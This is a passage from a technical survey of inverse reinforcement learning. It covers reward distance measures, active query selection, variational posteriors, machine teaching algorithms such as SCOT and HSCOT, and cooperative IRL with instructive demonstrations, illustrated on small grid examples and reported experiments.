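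STARC distances do use them. Skalse and colleagues define a whole family, all computed in three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping, or by how they divide the same expected reward among an action's possible outcomes.
2. Divide each standard version by its size.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

For the table, the standard version is how much better each action is than the average action in its cell, assuming the agent moves at random afterwards. The final step halves the straight-line distance, so the result lies between 0 and 1. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) interprets 0 as the same ranking of policies and 1 as the opposite ranking. It puts unrelated rewards near 0.5, although two rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart on this scale.

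The STARC distance is larger for the harmless error because it depends on all policies, including bad ones. For example, the agent could bump into the wall three times before taking the detour. Under the true weights of −1 and −4, this route is 0.62 worse than crossing grey, but under the learned weights of −1 and −10 it is much better. An optimal agent never has to make that comparison in this grid, but it does when the detour is longer, as in the earlier example with ten white cells.

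Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. When the distance is small, an agent that switches to a policy the learned reward prefers can lose only a small share of the range of true values, and when it is large, some such switch loses a lot, though not necessarily the switch to the learned reward's optimal policy. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random decision processes with 32 states, the correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. A STARC distance that measured size and distance differently reached 0.873.

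Regret is therefore the right score for an agent that will stay in the same grid. A STARC distance or regret on held-out layouts is more informative for a reward that has to work outside that grid.

### Letting the learner ask

A learner with a posterior can work out which demonstration would teach it most by calculating its expected information gain. This is the average amount that the possible routes would change its belief, with each route weighted by its predicted probability. Before the update in the six-cell grid, the learner is uncertain whether the weights are (−1, −1) or (−1, −4). If it considers only the most direct route around the grey cell and the most direct route across it, the expected gain is 0.26 bits for a demonstration starting at the top right and 0.19 bits for one starting at the bottom middle. The gain is zero for a demonstration starting at the bottom left, because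 both sets of weights predict the same behaviour there.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two goals for these queries: gaining information about the reward itself (Reward-EIG) and gaining information about where the learner's current policy makes serious mistakes (PAC-EIG). If only (−1, −4) and (−1, −10) remained possible, a learner using Reward-EIG would keep making queries, but one using PAC-EIG would stop because both lead to the same best action in every cell.

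The paper shows that simpler rules can fail badly. Under one earlier rule, the learner asks for a demonstration from the cell where the expert's next action is hardest to predict. The paper tested this rule on a 6 by 6 grid with a goal worth 100, ordinary cells worth −1 and three kinds of obstacle with unknown penalties between 0 and 100. One corner was a jail that the agent could not leave. All actions were equally good there, so the expert acted at random, and the learner asked about the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Both information-based rules found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs.

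Under another rule, ActiveVaR, the learner asks about the cell from which it could plausibly lose the most. In one example, the learner has to choose between +2 and −2 in the first cell and between +10 and −10 in the next, without knowing which action is which. The possible loss is greatest from the first cell because a learner starting there faces both choices, so the learner asks about that cell. With γ = 0.9 and either cell equally likely as the start, this lowers the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while asking about the second cell would lower it to 1.

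In practice ActiveVaR did much better than this example suggests. On random 8 by 8 grids with a different reward in each cell, it roughly matched both information-based rules. The rules differed more on 10 by 10 grids where every run began in one of two cells. A version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to cells the learner expects to visit reached zero regret there by query 50. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR had higher regret because they also queried parts of the grid that did not matter.

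PAC-EIG also has a guaranteed upper bound on the number of queries it needs, but the bound is extremely loose. For a 10 by 10 grid with the paper's settings, the bound is about 9 trillion queries for a 90% chance of being within 0.1 of the optimum.

The learner can choose the layout as well as the starting cell. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gave a learner 100 random mazes with 49 cells and three goals of unknown value. The learner picked the maze that would reveal most about the directions in weight space that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The learned reward was scored by its regret in the worst of the 100 mazes. Picking mazes this way took 20 demonstrations to reach the score that took 100 when the learner cycled through the mazes.

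The rule often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, and from this the learner inferred that all the cells the expert could reach had the same reward. Villin and colleagues can prove their guarantee only if the learner first cycles through the mazes for a while, but in the experiment this warm-up slowed the learner down. Choosing environments helps only if they reveal different information. When the researchers built sets of environments that all revealed the same information, every method did about equally well.

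### Checking a faster method against an exact one

All these Bayesian learners need samples from the posterior, which are slow to compute. In the active-learning experiments, drawing them took about five seconds per query on the 6 by 6 grid and up to five minutes on the 10 by 10 grid. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces sampling with QVIRL, which fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the posterior.

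QVIRL saves time by learning the values of actions first and working out the rewards from them. Getting from rewards to values requires planning, but the other direction takes one subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b).

In the top-right cell of the six-cell grid, going down has a value of −3.439, and the best action in the next cell has a value of −2.71. The reward is therefore −3.439 + 0.9 × 2.71 = −1, which is the weight for white.

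The paper tested QVIRL on 100 random 8 by 8 grids. The learner saw five demonstrations of five steps each, from an expert with β = 2. A slower sampling method provided 5,000 draws from the correct posterior for comparison. The paper also tested AVRIL, an earlier fast method.

| | Sampling | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Log-density of the true reward (higher is better) | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
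| Return of the learned policy (random = 0, optimal = 100) | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

A 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals do, while AVRIL's are far too narrow. Even the correct posterior gives a return of only 75, because the demonstrations cover at most 25 of the 64 cells. When the learners could choose where each further demonstration started, QVIRL nearly matched sampling over 30 queries, but AVRIL stopped improving after about 10.

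A posterior also lets the learner act cautiously. In the small grid with one unknown cell, the plan with the highest expected value went through that cell. Valuing the cell at two standard deviations below its mean lowered the value of going through from 8.0 to 2.7, which made going around the better plan.

These results rely on the learner knowing β. The paper also tested QVIRL with wrong values of β, on experts ranging from random to optimal. With few demonstrations, QVIRL predicted the expert's best action most accurately when it assumed a noisier expert than the real one. Overall, setting β slightly too low was safer than setting it too high, because a learner that sets it too high treats the expert's mistakes as deliberate choices.

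The last test used two Atari games, with screen images instead of a table of cells. After 20 demonstrations, QVIRL scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior. QVIRL also assigned much higher probability to the expert's moves in games it had not seen. These scores measure play and prediction, but not whether the posterior over rewards is right. A direct check of the posterior was possible only on the small grids, where exact sampling is feasible.

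## Which demonstrations and other feedback teach a reward with the fewest examples?

A learner that chooses its own queries has to estimate which demonstration would help it most, because it does not know the reward. A teacher who knows the ground-truth weights can work this out. In machine teaching, the teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that brings a learner to a chosen result. For IRL, Brown and Niekum state the problem as

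minimise |D| subject to w·(μ_best − μ_learner) ≤ ε.

Here D is the set of demonstrations, w is the vector of true reward weights, and μ_best and μ_learner are the feature counts of the optimal policy and of the policy the learner adopts after seeing D. The left side of the constraint is the learner's regret. The teacher can measure the size of D in whole routes or in single moves (state-action pairs). The constraint is on the learner's behaviour rather than its weights because optimal demonstrations are usually consistent with a whole cone of weights.

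There are too many possible sets of demonstrations for the teacher to run the learner on each one. In the 8 by 8 grid with mud and a cliff, a demonstration can start in any of 63 cells. Even with only one route per starting cell, that makes 2⁶³ sets, or about 9 quintillion.

### Shrinking the volume

In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) measure the learner's remaining uncertainty by the volume of the consistent set. Their algorithm estimates this volume by drawing many random weight vectors from a box and computing the share that satisfies every inequality so far. It keeps adding the demonstration that lowers this share the most until the share is small enough.

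On the six-cell grid, with both weights between −1 and 1, the options for the first demonstration are:

| Starting cell | Share of weights still consistent |
|---|---|
| Bottom left | 50% |
| Grey | 25% |
| Bottom middle or bottom right | 12.5% |
| Top right | 4.6% |

The algorithm starts at the top right, and no further demonstration lowers the share.

Cakmak and Lopes tested the algorithm on two maps with three features each. On one map, the agent heads for a single goal over light and dark ground. If the reward penalizes both kinds of ground equally, the algorithm starts its demonstration at the furthest cell from which the two routes to the goal are equally long. If dark ground is penalized more, it starts where the long light route is only just better than the short dark one, which shows the learner how much worse dark ground must be. On the other map, which has two goals, the algorithm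 needs more than one demonstration, because a learner that sees only a route to one goal could infer that the other should be avoided. Teaching the same tasks with optimal demonstrations from random starting cells took about 16 times as many demonstrations on the first map and 8 times as many on the second.

But volume is a poor guide to when the teacher can stop. On the first map, the algorithm chose only one demonstration in both tasks. That demonstration left 16% of the weights consistent when the two kinds of ground had the same penalty, but only 0.06% when dark ground had a larger one, so a threshold that suits one task doesn't suit the other. Brown and Niekum object more generally that a small volume does not guarantee a small regret, so somebody has to tune the threshold for every grid.

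Ties cause a more serious error. Suppose a grid has white, grey and red cells, and grey and red are equally bad. From some cell, one optimal route crosses a grey cell and another crosses a red cell at the same step. If the teacher demonstrates both routes, the learner can infer that

w_grey ≥ w_red and w_red ≥ w_grey, so w_grey = w_red.

This equation describes a plane in the three-dimensional space of weights, and a plane has no volume. The algorithm therefore calculates that no uncertainty is left and stops, even if the learner can't yet infer how much worse grey and red are than white. In an example from Brown and Niekum, it stops without showing what to do from the top right cell. Only ties between routes with different feature counts cause this problem. The 126 routes over the top of the 8 by 8 grid all have the same counts, so comparing them gives 0 ≥ 0, which doesn't exclude any weights.

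Random sampling also becomes unreliable as the number of features grows. With eight features, the consistent set can be so small a part of the box that no sampled vector falls inside it. The algorithm then estimates the set's volume as zero and again stops too early.

### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum avoid volumes altogether. A learner whose weights lie in the cone of the full optimal policy has zero regret (unless its reward is the same everywhere), so it is enough to show the learner every inequality that forms an edge of that cone. This turns teaching into the set cover problem, a standard problem in computer science in which one has to cover a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. The items are the inequalities, and each demonstration covers some of them. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), has five steps:

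1. Solve the grid once for the true weights, and compute the discounted feature counts that follow each action in each cell.
2. Write down the inequality for every optimal action and every alternative to it.
3. Scale the inequalities to the same length and delete duplicates. Then delete any inequality that the others imply, using a linear program to check each one.
4. Generate a demonstration from every possible starting cell and list the remaining inequalities that it covers.
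5. Pick the demonstration that covers the most uncovered inequalities, and repeat until none is left.

On the six-cell grid, step 2 gives the 15 inequalities listed earlier, and step 3 leaves only w_white ≤ 0 and w_grey ≤ 2.71 w_white. Every demonstration covers w_white ≤ 0, but only the one from the top right also covers w_grey ≤ 2.71 w_white, so SCOT picks that one and stops. If each demonstration were a single move, the move down from the top right would be enough.

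The algorithm doesn't need to run the learner, and it solves the grid only once. But it may show more demonstrations than a particular learner needs, because it protects against a learner that picks the worst weights in the consistent set. A learner with a good prior might act well after fewer demonstrations.

### The test on random grids

Brown and Niekum compared the two algorithms on 20 random 9 by 9 grids. Each cell had one of eight features, γ was 0.95, and each demonstration was a single move. A Bayesian learner then searched for the reward that made the demonstrations most probable.

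| Method | Moves shown | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10,000 samples | 3.9 | 1.722 | 44% | 248 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 19% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| SCOT without deleting implied inequalities | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| Random moves | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10% | 0 |

SCOT taught almost perfect behaviour in about a second. The volume method took nearly three hours in its best run and stopped after half as many moves. With more samples, it stopped later and had a lower loss, which suggests that sampling error caused much of the problem. A further test on 6 by 6 grids supports this, because the volume method still showed too few demonstrations with 10 or more features, even though the teacher followed a policy without ties.

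The result looks less dramatic next to the random baseline. Brown and Niekum drew 20 optimal moves at random per grid (the average of 17.7 presumably counts repeated moves once). These taught far better behaviour than the volume method's 8.5 moves, mostly because there were more of them. SCOT used about as many moves as the random baseline, but its choice of moves reduced the share of wrong actions from 10% to 0.7% and the loss from 0.015 to 0.001. Random teaching lost little reward in absolute terms, so many of its wrong actions must have been nearly as good as the right ones.

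### What the guarantee covers

SCOT's first k demonstrations cover at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as many inequalities as the best k demonstrations would. This follows from a theorem that compares a greedy algorithm with the best possible choice of the same number of items, given in the survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026). Brown and Niekum incorrectly describe SCOT as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest number of demonstrations.

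The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a demonstration never covers more new inequalities later than it would have covered earlier. If the greedy algorithm's picks so far cover fewer inequalities than the best k demonstrations, adding all k would close the gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it on its own. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After k picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

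The number of demonstrations needed to cover everything has a weaker bound. Greedy set cover uses at most 1 + ln Q times as many sets as necessary, where Q is the number of items to cover, and no fast algorithm can do essentially better unless P = NP. Harris and Nagarajan (2024) review these results in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*. *Tight Approximation Bounds for Maximum Multi-Coverage* (2019) also gives the logarithmic bound for covering everything and the 63% bound for covering as much as possible with a fixed number of sets.

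Suppose a cone has 20 edges and three well-chosen demonstrations would cover them all. Each demonstration SCOT picks then covers at least a third of the edges still uncovered, so the number left falls at least as fast as 20, 13, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1, 0. The first three picks cover at least 15 edges, but this argument guarantees only that SCOT finishes within seven. SCOT can pick more demonstrations than necessary even in a tiny problem. If one demonstration covers inequalities 1 to 3, another covers 4 to 6, and a third covers 2 to 5, SCOT picks the third first and then needs the other two as well, although those two alone would have been enough. The learner's behaviour is still optimal once SCOT has covered every inequality, even if the set is larger than necessary.

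Cakmak and Lopes apply the 63% bound to the volume that their demonstrations remove, which is a suitable quantity for it. However, the bound is weak for teaching, because a greedy set of demonstrations could leave 37% of the volume when the best set of the same size would leave 1%.

### A yardstick for active learners

SCOT needs the optimal policy, so a learner cannot use it to choose queries, but it can serve as a benchmark for an active learner's queries. Brown and Niekum made this comparison on 100 random 10 by 10 grids with 10 features. For each query, the learner picked a starting cell and received an optimal route of 20 moves from there.

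Three rules of the kinds compared earlier did about equally well at first: asking where the expert's action is hardest to predict, asking for the most informative demonstration, and ActiveVaR. With more queries, asking about hard-to-predict actions did no better than random queries, while the other two rules did better. ActiveVaR's performance came close to SCOT's.

Brown and Niekum present SCOT's result as an approximate lower bound on the number of queries. It is not strict because of the logarithmic bound, so a learner could in principle need fewer queries than SCOT. But if a learner needs far more queries than SCOT, better queries must exist.

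### Teaching that adapts to the learner

SCOT chooses all its demonstrations in advance. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) instead studies teachers that choose each demonstration based on what the learner gets wrong, as a driving instructor would. The learner applies the maximum-entropy update described earlier after each demonstration, using the counts it expects from that demonstration's starting cell.

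Kamalaruban and colleagues compare two teachers. The omniscient teacher knows the learner's weights and update rule, and picks the optimal demonstration that will bring the weights closest to a target. The black-box teacher, which knows neither, tests the learner from time to time and demonstrates wherever the learner's reward differs most from the demonstration's.

The two can disagree even on the six-cell grid. Suppose a learner knows that white is −1, believes that grey is also −1, and considers only the direct routes. With β = 1 and a step size of 1, the two most useful starting cells compare as follows:

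| Start | Learner crosses grey | True reward lost | Grey weight after a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | 82% of the time | 0.96 | −1.74 |
| Bottom middle | 50% of the time | 1.35 | −1.45 |

The omniscient teacher starts at the top right because starting there moves the weight further towards −4. The black-box teacher starts at the bottom middle, where the learner's mistakes lose more reward.

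Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the omniscient teacher needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε) to bring the learner within ε of the expert's reward. Each additional digit of accuracy therefore takes about the same number of extra demonstrations. The proof makes the strong assumption that some optimal demonstration always moves the weights almost directly towards the target. In the six-cell grid, an optimal demonstration never contains more grey than the learner predicts, so it can only lower the grey weight. If that weight started at −6, no optimal demonstration could raise it to −4.

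They tested both teachers on a simulated road with 40 lanes of 20 cells. The car always moves forward and can steer left, steer right or go straight. The eight features have weights chosen by hand, including −10 for hitting a pedestrian, −5 for hitting a car, −1 for a stone and −0.5 for grass. The learner had already seen lanes with cars and stones, but still had to learn about grass, pedestrians and a lane reserved for cars with several passengers.

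The learner's weights reached the target fastest with the omniscient teacher. The black-box teacher was slower but still much faster than random demonstrations, even though it tested the learner only once every five demonstrations. On lanes that included the reserved lane, the black-box teacher reduced the lost reward even faster than the omniscient teacher. Most of its demonstrations were on lanes with features that were new to the learner, although it had no instruction to favor them.

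This strategy can backfire when the learner cannot represent the reward. In a second test, the reserved lane was worth +1 without police and carried a penalty of 5 with police, a reward that no weighted sum of the eight features can express. The black-box teacher kept demonstrating the one kind of lane that the learner could not master, and did worse overall than random teaching.

### Four kinds of feedback

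A teacher can do more than demonstrate. Larian and colleagues, who proved that feedback from one layout may not determine the weights, also compare four kinds of feedback. If the person giving it never makes mistakes, each kind shows that one route is at least as good as another:

w·(μ_preferred − μ_other) ≥ 0.

The kinds of feedback differ in which routes they compare and how many inequalities each piece provides. The examples below use the six-cell grid with true weights of −1 and −4, and all routes start at the top right.

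| Feedback | What it compares | Example | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The best action with every alternative, in each cell on the route | Going around the grey cell | w_grey ≤ 2.71 w_white and w_white ≤ 0 |
| Comparison | Any two routes | Crossing grey is better than bumping into the wall twice and then going around | w_grey ≥ 4.10 w_white |
| Correction | The agent's route with an improved one from the same start | Going around instead of crossing grey | w_grey ≤ 2.71 w_white |
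| Emergency stop | Carrying on with standing still for the same length of time | Stopping the agent just before it crosses grey | w_grey ≤ 1.9 w_white |

Demonstrations provide the most information per item. The demonstration from the top right has four moves with three alternatives each, so it gives 12 inequalities (though many repeat each other), while every other kind of feedback gives one. Larian and colleagues measured this on a small grid of white and grey cells. They drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback of one kind, computed the share of weights still consistent with that feedback, and repeated this 100 times for each number of pieces.

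Demonstrations left the smallest share of rewards consistent with the feedback at every budget, and a single one already ruled out most rewards. Comparisons left a much larger share at first but reduced it steadily, and came close to demonstrations after about 15. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off early because new items mostly repeated what earlier ones had shown. The paper describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations as the budget grows, but in its measurements demonstrations are still ahead at 20 items. The budget counts a demonstration and a comparison as one item each, although a person may need much longer to give a demonstration.

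With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the reward more than demonstrations do. Demonstrations from a perfect expert only compare the best behaviour with alternatives, so they can't show which of two poor routes is worse. In the six-cell grid, if the white weight is −1, demonstrations show that the grey weight is at most −2.71 but set no lower limit. Comparisons can set one, because crossing grey is better than bumping into the wall twice and going around, but worse than bumping into it once and going around. Together, these two comparisons place the grey weight between −4.10 and −3.44 and narrow the 20-degree cone to 2.5 degrees.

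Larian and colleagues prove the general result by treating each of the other kinds of feedback as a special case of a comparison, so the set of all possible comparisons provides every inequality that the other kinds do. To show that comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards, they assume that at least one comparison gives the learner information that the other kind of feedback does not. This assumption would fail in a grid where every kind of feedback provides the same information.

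### Choosing layouts first, then feedback

Larian and colleagues extend SCOT to several layouts and all four kinds of feedback. Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), starts by listing every different inequality that any available feedback could produce in any training layout. It then makes two greedy passes:

1. Pick the layout that can produce the most inequalities not yet covered. Repeat until the chosen layouts can produce the whole list.
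2. Within those layouts, pick the piece of feedback that covers the most inequalities not yet covered. Repeat until the feedback covers the whole list.

This order prioritizes using few layouts over using little feedback, which suits a teacher for whom setting up a new environment takes more effort than giving another demonstration. Greedy set cover guarantees only a logarithmic approximation in each pass, so neither number is necessarily the smallest possible.

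HSCOT removes duplicate inequalities but lacks SCOT's step for removing those implied by others, so it may collect more feedback than the learner needs. In Brown and Niekum's test, skipping that step raised the number of moves from 17.2 to 66.7 with almost no improvement in behaviour.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT in two environments, each with 50 layouts that shared the same true weights. One was a 6 by 6 grid with features drawn at random for each layout. The other was a lava grid built with MiniGrid, with four features chosen by hand:

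| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | −1 |
| On lava | −8 |
| Next to lava | −2 |
| Each step | −0.05 |

With these weights, standing next to lava is as bad as being two cells further from the goal. The step cost is so small that a learner could get it quite wrong and rarely lose much reward.

In each run, the researchers set aside 10 of the 50 layouts for testing. The learner used the maximum-margin method of Abbeel and Ng. For comparison, the researchers also tested uniform teaching, which drew the same amount of feedback at random from all the training layouts. They repeated everything 10 times with new layouts and feedback.

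On the 6 by 6 grids, HSCOT had zero regret on the held-out layouts with every kind of feedback, while uniform teaching always left substantial regret. On the lava grids, HSCOT came close to zero and uniform teaching again did worse. Combining demonstrations with one other kind of feedback also brought HSCOT's regret close to zero in both environments. A map of all 50 lava layouts shows an average regret of 0.188 after teaching with emergency stops, compared with zero for each of the other kinds of feedback.

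Under uniform teaching on the lava grids, however, emergency stops did better than comparisons. People stop an agent when it is about to enter lava, so a stop usually reveals something about the most important weight. Two randomly chosen routes rarely differ in how much lava they touch, so comparing them rarely reveals anything about that weight. The value of a kind of feedback therefore depends on both what it could show in principle and how the teacher selects it.

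Larian and colleagues also report that HSCOT covered every inequality on the list, while uniform teaching covered only a small part. Full coverage is expected because HSCOT continues until it has covered everything. Since the list can include inequalities implied by others, low coverage doesn't necessarily mean the learner knows little about the weights.

The number of different layouts used was more similar:

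| Feedback | 6 by 6 grid: HSCOT | 6 by 6 grid: uniform | Lava grid: HSCOT | Lava grid: uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

These figures suggest the budgets were small. Five or six random draws from 40 training layouts give an average of 5.2 different ones, so HSCOT probably taught the 6 by 6 grids with about that many demonstrations. With so few, a random teacher can easily miss an important inequality. HSCOT used slightly fewer layouts than uniform teaching, so its advantage must come mainly from which layouts and feedback it chose. Uniform teaching picks both at random, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of choosing layouts from the benefit of choosing feedback within them.

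## When should a teacher depart from optimal behaviour?

The demonstrations in the previous section were all optimal, and the teacher only chose which ones to show. A teacher can also act suboptimally on purpose. This loses some reward during the demonstration, but is worthwhile if the learner later earns more because of what it inferred.

### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this trade-off as a game between a human and a robot. At each step both see the state, choose an action and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Only the human knows θ, the parameters of the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, θ is the weight vector w. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching the human.

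The robot's aim is always to earn reward for the human. If it watches someone make coffee, it should learn that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. The game has no separate reward for teaching or learning, so the human benefits from informing the robot only because a better-informed robot earns more for both of them.

Finding the best pair of policies is hard because a plan has to specify what the human would do for every possible θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) avoids searching through all these combinations. Since the human knows θ, their best action for each θ can be computed directly from the robot's plan. In a cooking game with three possible recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the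 new one took 0.16 seconds. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a neural network to predict rewards and human actions, so it can plan in a much larger game where an assistant helps build a house in Minecraft without knowing the design.

Learning from demonstrations is a special case in which the human first acts while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone. The robot learns nothing more once it acts alone, so its best policy is the optimal one for its average estimate of θ, as in Bayesian IRL. If the human gives expert demonstrations, maximising reward without considering what the robot will infer, the robot's best response is ordinary IRL. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert demonstrations are not always the human's best response to a robot that uses IRL.

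### Paperclips and staples

The proof uses a small example. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees the choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

An expert makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. It makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, where all three options are worth the same. If a robot that expects an expert sees two paperclips, it infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. At that average, 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5. Then 90 of either item are worth 45, so it makes 50 of each.

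The human can predict these responses and compare the totals:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

One of each is the best choice when neither 92θ nor 92(1 − θ) is above 51, which means

41/92 ≤ θ ≤ 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554.

At θ = 0.49, for example, making one of each instead of two staples reduces the human's own reward by 0.02 but raises the value of what the robot makes from 45.9 to 50.

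The robot has no reason to change its responses. When it sees one of each, θ could now be anywhere in this range, but the average is still 0.5. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies are in equilibrium.

The human still has to weigh the reward lost by signalling against the improvement in the robot's output. A robot that knew θ would make 50 of each whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9 (about 0.444 to 0.556), which is slightly wider than the range in which the human makes one of each. At θ = 0.555, making one of each would lower the reward from the human's items by 0.11 and raise the reward from the robot's by only 0.05, so the human makes two paperclips.

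### A rule for instructive demonstrations

In a grid, finding the human's exact best response requires planning over everything the robot might come to believe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a way to approximate this response when the reward is a weighted sum of features. It produces an instructive demonstration, one chosen for what the robot will infer from it.

A robot that learns by matching feature counts tries to reproduce the counts in the demonstration, so the human wants the demonstration's counts, φ(τ), to be close to φ_w, the average counts the robot would expect from a demonstrator with the true weights. If the two are equal, the true weights fit the demonstration perfectly.

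The right measure of a mismatch would be the robot's regret, but the human would have to run the learner and plan with its answer for every possible demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the squared distance between the counts instead. Adding the reward that the human earns during the demonstration gives the rule: choose the route τ that maximises

w·φ(τ) − η‖φ_w − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward earned during the demonstration. The second is a penalty for showing counts that would mislead the learner. The number η sets how much reward the human will give up for a closer match, and η = 0 gives an expert demonstration.

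Linear features make the rule practical because both terms depend on the route only through its k feature counts. The teacher computes φ_w once and can then score any route without running the learner. But squared distance treats equal errors in all features the same, even if some have little effect on the robot's later behaviour.

In the six-cell grid, suppose a teacher can show four runs from the top right. The learner uses maximum-entropy IRL with β = 1, with the white weight fixed at its known value of −1 and only the two direct routes included. Under this model, a demonstrator with the true grey weight of −4 crosses the grey cell 24% of the time. The teacher can nearly match this by crossing once and taking the detour three times, which gives an estimated grey weight of −3.93. Four optimal runs would all avoid the grey cell, so the estimate would fall without limit.

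The deliberate crossing lowers the total reward by 1.161, or 0.29 per run on average. It reduces the squared distance between the average counts from 0.384 to 0.001, so under the rule the teacher should cross if η is above about 0.76. The better estimate is useful if the layout changes. With ten white cells on the detour instead of three, the agent should cross the grey cell, and a learner with an estimate of −3.93 would do so.

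### The grid experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule with a simulated human on a navigation grid. The human starts in the middle and steers the robot for the first half of the steps. The robot then starts from a random cell and steers itself for the second half. The reward uses radial basis features, whose centres both the human and the robot know. Each weight comes from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1.

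The experiment compared expert and instructive demonstrations with either 3 or 10 features, using a random sample of 500 reward weight vectors. Both kinds of demonstration faced the same rewards. The robot estimated the weights by maximum-entropy IRL and then acted on its estimate. The researchers set η by cross-validation before the game began. They used three scores, all of which are better when lower:

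- regret
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the routes that the true and learned weights predict
- the straight-line distance between the true and learned rewards of all the cells

In one pair of demonstrations, the expert went straight to the cell with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that cell was but little else. The instructive demonstration visited both areas of high reward, and the robot's inferred map was much closer to the true one.

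Instructive demonstrations did better on all three scores, with F statistics above 962 and p-values below 0.0001. F compares the difference between the two kinds of demonstration with the random variation in the results. Values this high mean the advantage was very consistent, but they do not measure how much reward it saved.

The advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, as measured by the divergence and the distance between rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this as evidence that three features are easier to teach. This is probably because a single route can match three feature counts more closely than ten.

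The three scores agreed poorly. Their Cronbach's α, which approaches 1 when scores rise and fall together, was 0.47, so the researchers analysed each separately. The disagreement is unsurprising, since even a large error in a weight may cause no regret.

The comparison favoured the instructive teacher, who knew exactly how the robot would learn. It also left out a noisily rational demonstrator, the kind the robot's model assumes. Such a demonstrator might have matched the expected counts better than the expert did without trying to teach, so it is unclear how much of the gain required deliberate teaching.

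### How much noise should the robot expect?

A follow-up experiment varied β, the robot's assumption about how reliably the human picks good routes. With instructive demonstrations, regret was lowest at an intermediate β. The table uses the six-cell grid to show why, giving the share of runs in which the robot would expect a crossing, again considering only the two direct routes from the top right.

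| Assumed β | Grey weight −4 | Grey weight −6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 24% | 5% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | almost 0% |

At β = 0 the robot treats behaviour as independent of the weights, so it can't learn from any demonstration. At β = 10 it predicts a detour almost every time for both weights, so the teacher has no good way to show which is correct. Even one crossing in four runs would mislead it into inferring a grey weight of −2.83. At β = 1 it predicts clearly different behaviour for the two weights, so the teacher can choose runs that match only one of them.

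### Learners that expect to be taught

The robots above benefit from teaching but interpret every demonstration as an attempt to earn reward. A learner that knows it has a teacher can also draw conclusions from what the teacher did not show. Brown and Niekum build this into Bayesian IRL with an algorithm called Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). It uses the likelihood

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · infoGap(D, R)) × Π P(a | s, R).

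The product is the usual probability of the demonstrated moves under a candidate reward R. The first factor lowers the probability of R if the demonstrations D would be an odd choice for teaching R. Here λ is the learner's confidence that the demonstrator is trying to be informative, and λ = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian IRL.

The algorithm computes the information gap for each candidate reward as follows:

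1. Find the optimal policy for the candidate, and list the inequalities that define its consistent set.
2. Score how closely the inequalities from the actual demonstrations match that list, based on the angles between them.
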